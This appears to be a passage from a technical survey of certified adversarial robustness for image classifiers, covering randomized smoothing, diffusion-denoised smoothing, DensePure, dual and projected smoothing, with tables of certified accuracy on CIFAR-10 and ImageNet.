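With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.64. A defender cannot compute p exactly for a neural network, so the certification procedure estimates it from samples. The procedure picks a label using 100 noisy copies, then counts how many of 100,000 fresh copies receive that label and computes a lower confidence bound on p. If 90,000 do, the bound at 99.9% confidence is 0.897 and the radius is 0.63, so estimating p barely reduces the radius in this example.

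Sampling matters more when the vote is nearly unanimous. If all 100,000 copies agree, the bound is 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993, and the radius is about 1.9. This radius covers any change to three greyscale pixels, which has an ℓ2 size of at most 1.73, but not every change to four. Turning a single pixel of a colour photograph from black to white also has an ℓ2 size of 1.73. The idealised recovery theorems allowed changes to 341 or 381 pixels, but only for generators with random weights. Adding copies increases the radius slowly, from 1.6 for a unanimous vote of 10,000 copies to 2.2 for a million.

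A majority vote over DiffPure's runs is a smoothed classifier, because DiffPure starts by adding Gaussian noise and the remaining steps can be treated as the base classifier f. Its usual noise level for ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10 corresponds to σ ≈ 0.17 when pixels run from 0 to 1. At that level, even a unanimous vote of 100,000 runs would certify a radius of only about 0.65. Those attacks can reach an ℓ2 size of 1.74, so the vote could not confirm DiffPure's robust accuracy of about 46%.

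### Denoising before the vote

Increasing σ increases the radius for a given p, but f then has to recognise much noisier images. On CIFAR-10, noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical length of 28, over 40 times the radius of 0.64. Ordinary networks perform poorly on such noisy images. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) compared networks trained with and without noisy images. At this noise level, smoothing certified the correct label at radius 0 for 63.4% of CIFAR-10 images with noise training and 8.4% without it. On ImageNet the figures were 56.5% and 0.4%.

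In 2020 Salman and colleagues introduced denoised smoothing, which puts a denoiser in front of an unchanged classifier. They trained the denoiser either to reproduce the clean pixels or to preserve the classifier's label for the clean image. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) report in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* that training to preserve the label gave better results.

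Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced the custom denoiser with an existing diffusion model. Their base classifier f works as follows:

1. Take an image to which the smoothing procedure has added noise of size σ.
2. Find the stage of the diffusion process at which (1 − α)/α = σ², with σ measured on the model's own pixel scale. Multiply the noisy image by √α to match the images the model saw at that stage in training.
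3. Run the diffusion network once to estimate the clean image.
4. Label the estimate with an ordinary classifier.

They repeated this for 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 image and 10,000 of each ImageNet image, then applied the smoothing theorem.

The certificate does not require clean images to lie near a generator's range, or the denoised image to resemble the clean one. If the denoiser does badly, f usually mislabels more copies, so p falls and the radius shrinks. The procedure abstains if p falls below one half. If the denoiser consistently turned cats into dogs, an image of a cat would still get a certificate, but for the label "dog".

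One denoising step worked better than the usual long sequence of steps that each add fresh noise. The single estimate is blurry but mostly faithful, while the long sequence adds sharp details that may belong to another class. However, Carlini and colleagues found that a sampler with no fresh noise raised one classifier's accuracy on denoised CIFAR-10 images from 35.8% to 53.8% at σ = 1, though it ran the diffusion network 35 times per copy.

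They also tested why diffusion models beat earlier denoisers, and found that training on other noise levels evidently helped. On images with noise of σ = 0.5, a classifier reached 72.3% accuracy when the denoiser had been trained on the full range of noise levels, compared with 60.1% when it had been trained only at σ = 0.5.

### DensePure and votes within votes

*DensePure* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) keeps the long reverse process and tries to average out its errors. For each noisy copy, it runs the process several times with different random numbers, labels each result and takes a majority vote. The winning label counts as one vote in the outer smoothing procedure.

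Their theory explains what a perfect diffusion model would do with an attacked image x′. The reverse process would return a clean image x with probability density proportional to

p(x) · exp(−‖x − x′‖₂²/(2σ²)),

where p(x) is the density of natural images. It therefore favours images that are both common and close to x′. Xiao and colleagues analyse a simpler purifier that always returns the image with the highest value of this expression.

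Suppose a clean image x₀ and a differently labelled image x₁ are a distance D apart. The simplified purifier prefers x₀ to x₁ as long as the attacker moves less than

D/2 + σ² log(p(x₀)/p(x₁))/D

in the direction of x₁. If the two images are equally common, this is D/2, the same limit as for exact projection. With D = 5, σ = 0.5 and x₀ about 22,000 times as dense as x₁, the limit rises from 2.5 to 3. If x₁ is the denser one by that factor, the limit falls to 2, so a purifier of this kind protects unusual images less well.

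This result describes an idealised purifier, but DensePure's reported certificates do not depend on it because they come from counting the deployed system's votes. Xiao and colleagues reported an average improvement of 7% over existing methods on ImageNet.

The inner votes take a lot of computation. In *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) found that DensePure took 52 minutes to certify one ImageNet photograph, using 10,000 noisy copies on one graphics card.

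### Certified accuracy by radius

The tables give the percentage of test images that each method both labelled correctly and certified. Most rows use the best of up to three noise levels at each radius.

| ImageNet | ℓ2 radius 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on noisy images, Cohen and colleagues | 49 | 37 | 29 | 19 | 12 |
| Denoised smoothing with a custom denoiser | 33 | 14 | 6 | – | – |
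| One-step diffusion denoiser, Carlini and colleagues | 71.1 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 29.5 | 13.1 |
| Diffusion denoiser and adapted classifier, Hedayatnia and colleagues | 74 | 64 | 56 | 40 | 29 |

| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 radius 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denoised smoothing with a custom denoiser | 56.0 | 41.0 | 28.0 | 19.0 |
| One-step diffusion denoiser, Carlini and colleagues | 76.7 | 63.0 | 45.3 | 32.1 |
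| The same, with the classifier fine-tuned | 79.3 | 65.5 | 48.7 | 35.5 |
| Noised diffusion classifier | 82.2 | 70.7 | 54.5 | 38.2 |
| Diffusion denoiser and adapted classifier, Hedayatnia and colleagues | 69.6 | 62.8 | 54.6 | 46.6 |

The one-step diffusion denoiser improved certified accuracy most at small radii. At radius 3.0 on ImageNet, its certified accuracy was 13.1%, well below the 23.4% of the best earlier network trained on noise. Carlini and colleagues suspect that diffusion models invent content when an image is very noisy, which pushes votes towards other classes.

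Hedayatnia and colleagues address this by training the classifier on the denoiser's mistakes. If ε̂ is the network's estimate of the noise ε, the one-step output is

x + √((1 − α)/α) · (ε − ε̂).

Any error in the estimate remains in the image, multiplied by a factor that grows with the noise level. The classifier therefore receives images unlike those in its original training set, a problem known as covariate shift. Fine-tuning on randomly noised and denoised images helps. Hedayatnia and colleagues go further by taking a gradient step on the noise to make the denoised image harder to classify, then training on the result. They use this attack only during training, and certification still uses ordinary Gaussian noise.

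On CIFAR-10, this method has the best figure in the table at radius 1.0 and is practically tied for the best at 0.75, while the noised diffusion classifier leads at the two smaller radii. On ImageNet, Hedayatnia and colleagues lead at every radius shown, but they tested only 100 photographs. Their 74% could be off by about nine points, so its lead over 71.1% is not secure. Their leads over the original diffusion denoiser at radii 1.5 and 3.0 are much too large to be sampling error.

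Their method also certified 92.0% of 500 MNIST digits at radius 1.25. Exact projection could guarantee at most 1.05 for an average digit.

Lei and colleagues removed the separate denoiser. They trained one network to give similar internal features to versions of an image at neighbouring noise levels, then fine-tuned it to predict labels directly from noisy images. On ImageNet, it improved on the certified accuracy of Carlini and colleagues by 5.3% on average and by up to 11.6% at larger radii, with about 1/85 of the computation. The structure of the diffusion process was evidently useful for training even though the network never generates an image.

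### Guided denoising with a privacy budget

Guided purifiers such as GDMP steer their output towards the received image, which can bring back the perturbation. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) provides a way to guide purification and still obtain a certificate.

Their method starts from pure noise. At each step, the diffusion model predicts a clean image, and the method moves this prediction part of the way towards the real input before adding fresh noise. The attacker's change to a pixel enters step t multiplied by some weight w_t and masked by noise of size σ_t. Differential privacy, a theory of how much a randomised calculation reveals about its input, provides a way to add up the exposure. As long as

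Σ (w_t/σ_t)² ≤ 1/σ²

for every pixel, the whole sequence reveals no more about the perturbation than a single look at the image under noise of size σ. The radius formula of Cohen and colleagues then applies unchanged. Once a pixel has used up its budget, the process finishes without consulting the input for that pixel again.

On 250 ImageNet photographs, Shpilevskiy and colleagues measured certified accuracy at radius 0, where the correct label only needs a provable majority:

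| Method | σ = 1.0 | σ = 1.5 | σ = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step diffusion denoiser | 62.0% | 38.4% | 26.8% |
| DensePure, one inner vote | 57.6% | 40.0% | 25.6% |
| DensePure, five inner votes | 61.6% | 45.6% | 31.2% |
| Guided denoising, five inner votes | 60.4% | 46.8% | 32.0% |

The inner votes made more difference than the guidance. With five votes each, guided denoising and DensePure were about one point apart, well within the sampling error for 250 images.

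The printed algorithm also sets the budget to 1/σ, whereas the proof needs 1/σ². The two are equal at σ = 1, but at σ = 1.5 the algorithm would allow 0.67 instead of 0.44. This may be only a typo, but if the experiments used the printed version, guided denoising used more information from each image than the theorem permits at the noise levels where it gave better results.

### Noise levels that depend on the image

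A smoothed classifier needs little noise for high accuracy at small radii and a lot of noise to certify large ones. Choosing σ separately for each image can ease this trade-off, but doing so carelessly invalidates the certificate. If the clean image gets σ = 0.5 and the attacked one gets σ = 1, the system has applied two different smoothed classifiers, and the theorem does not guarantee that they agree.

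Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the certificate still holds if σ is constant throughout the certified ball. They ensure this with a second smoothed classifier that chooses σ. This classifier certifies its choice up to one radius, the image classifier certifies its label up to another, and the system reports the smaller radius. The two chances of error add up, so each classifier is allowed half of the usual 0.1%. Sun and colleagues have formalised their proofs in the proof checker Lean.

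On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5, the system certified 45.3% of images, compared with 39.2% for the best earlier method that varied the noise. On ImageNet at radius 1.0, the figures were 48.0% and 41.0%. At radius 2.0, the earlier method certified more, 25.2% against 17.0%.

Fixed noise still does better when the defender knows which radius matters. In the same ImageNet tests, an unmodified diffusion denoiser certified 52.4% at radius 1.0 with σ = 0.5, and 24.0% at radius 2.0 with σ = 1. The dual system has the advantage of working at both small and large radii in a single deployment. With 10,000 noisy copies, it took 22.6 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, compared with 14.1 for ordinary smoothing.

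### A faster calculation that does not certify the classifier

Lin and colleagues report the highest published numbers, with "certified" accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 81.1% at radius 0.5 and 75.2% at radius 1.0, in 0.7 seconds per image and without noise training. Instead of running the network on noisy copies, they approximate it by a linear function near x, derive an approximate distribution for its scores under noise, and draw 100,000 samples from a simplified version of that distribution. Because of these approximations, their results do not belong in the tables above.

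The confidence bound from those samples is correct for the simplified distribution, but the smoothing theorem needs a bound for the real f. Lin and colleagues prove only that one of the two approximations is close when the scores vary little, and they do not give the value of the constant in that result. The linear approximation assumes small noise, but noise with σ = 0.5 has a length of about 28 on CIFAR-10.

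In their own comparison, smoothing with real noisy copies certified the correct label at radius 0 for only 8.4% of images when the network had no noise training, while the approximation gave 85.4% for a network trained in the same way. Carlini and colleagues note that ordinary classifiers often have almost no accuracy left under attacks of ℓ2 size 0.5, so the approximation's result can't describe the network without smoothing either.

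The same comparison lists 78.4% at radius 0.5 and 74.0% at 1.0 for UCAN, a 2025 method that adds different amounts of noise to different pixels. Because uneven noise certifies an ellipsoid instead of a ball, these figures are comparable with the others only if the stated radius is the ellipsoid's shortest half-axis.

### Smoothing after a linear projection

Projection can also be part of a certified system. Pfrommer, Anderson and Sojoudi (2023), in *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness*, use a flat surface in place of a generator's curved range. They cite the failure of the sparse Fourier defence as a direct motivation. Their method finds the k directions in which the training images vary most and stores them as the columns of a matrix U. For each image x, it computes the k numbers Uᵀx, adds Gaussian noise to them, rebuilds an image and classifies it. It repeats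 these noisy steps many times and takes a majority vote.

If the vote has a certified radius R among the k numbers, the label is safe against every perturbation δ with

‖Uᵀδ‖₂ < R.

The projection removes the part of δ that lies outside the chosen directions, however large it is. The certified region is therefore a cylinder, bounded along the discarded directions only by the allowed range of pixel values. The proof does not depend on how close images are to the surface, and a matrix multiplication gives the exact projection, so there is no search that could get stuck.

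On CIFAR-10, Pfrommer and colleagues kept 450 of 3,072 directions, and clean accuracy fell from 87.8% to 85.8%. They also showed that ordinary networks are vulnerable along the discarded directions. With roughly four times the ℓ∞ limit, an attack confined to directions with little variation succeeded about as often as an unrestricted one.

An attacker who knows U can stay within the remaining 450 directions. The certified radii in those directions were similar to those of ordinary smoothing, so the worst-case ℓ2 guarantee hardly changed.

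Pfrommer and colleagues measure the gain by certified volume, the median of which rose from 10⁻⁴³⁷⁷ to at least 10⁻³¹⁷⁵. This factor of 10¹²⁰² is equivalent to stretching a region only about 2.5 times in each of 3,072 dimensions. The gain is useful against perturbations that ignore image structure, but much smaller against one designed to defeat the defence.

An earlier method, in *Adversarial robustness via robust low rank representations* (2020), also adds noise only within a low-dimensional subspace, so that the length of the noise grows with the dimension of the subspace instead of the number of pixels. For the same σ, noise in 450 dimensions is about 38% as long as noise in 3,072.

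### Cost, abstentions and failure probability

Certification takes far longer than ordinary classification. With 100,000 copies, Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds per ImageNet image, even without a diffusion model. Carlini and colleagues' system processed 825 CIFAR-10 copies per second, so certifying one image took about two minutes.

A defender who wants only a label can use fewer copies. With 100 copies, the ImageNet system of Cohen and colleagues took 0.15 seconds but abstained on 12% of images, compared with 1% for 10,000 copies. An attacker can make abstentions more common by moving an image almost to the edge of its certified ball, where the vote may be nearly tied. The certificate guarantees that the majority label stays the same within the ball, but a finite sample may not be enough to identify it.

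The certificate applies only to the majority vote over many noisy copies, so it does not protect a system that denoises each image once and accepts the result. Suppose σ = 0.5 and 90% of noisy copies get the right label, which gives a certified radius of 0.64. After a perturbation of size 0.5, the theorem guarantees only that at least 61% of noisy copies get the right label. The majority vote is still correct, but a single run could be wrong up to 39% of the time.

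*LipNeXt* (2026) argues that even a 0.1% failure probability makes smoothing unsuitable where guarantees must be absolute, and that reducing that probability takes many more copies. The first point is fair, but the second is overstated. For a unanimous vote of 100,000 copies at σ = 0.5, lowering the failure probability from 0.1% to 0.0001% reduces the certified radius only from 1.91 to 1.82.

### Small balls in high dimensions

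ℓ2 certificates are poorly suited to attacks that change every pixel slightly. An ℓ∞ perturbation of 4/255 on a 224 × 224 colour image can have an ℓ2 size of 6.1, twice the largest radius in the ImageNet table. Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images tolerate more noise because nearby pixels share much of their information, so σ and the radius can grow with resolution. The published radii are still too small to cover the ℓ∞ limits that purification studies use.

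Attacks on a few pixels cause the opposite problem. A radius of 3.0 on ImageNet covers arbitrary changes to two colour pixels but not three, whereas certificates designed for sparse attacks covered 16 pixels for half of the test images.

Results at large radii can also look better than they are, so *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* (2026) recommends reading certified accuracy together with ordinary accuracy. On CIFAR-10, which has ten equally common classes, a system that always answered "cat" would be correct and certified on 10% of images at any radius. The dual system of Sun and colleagues certified less than that at radius 2.0, at 6.7%.
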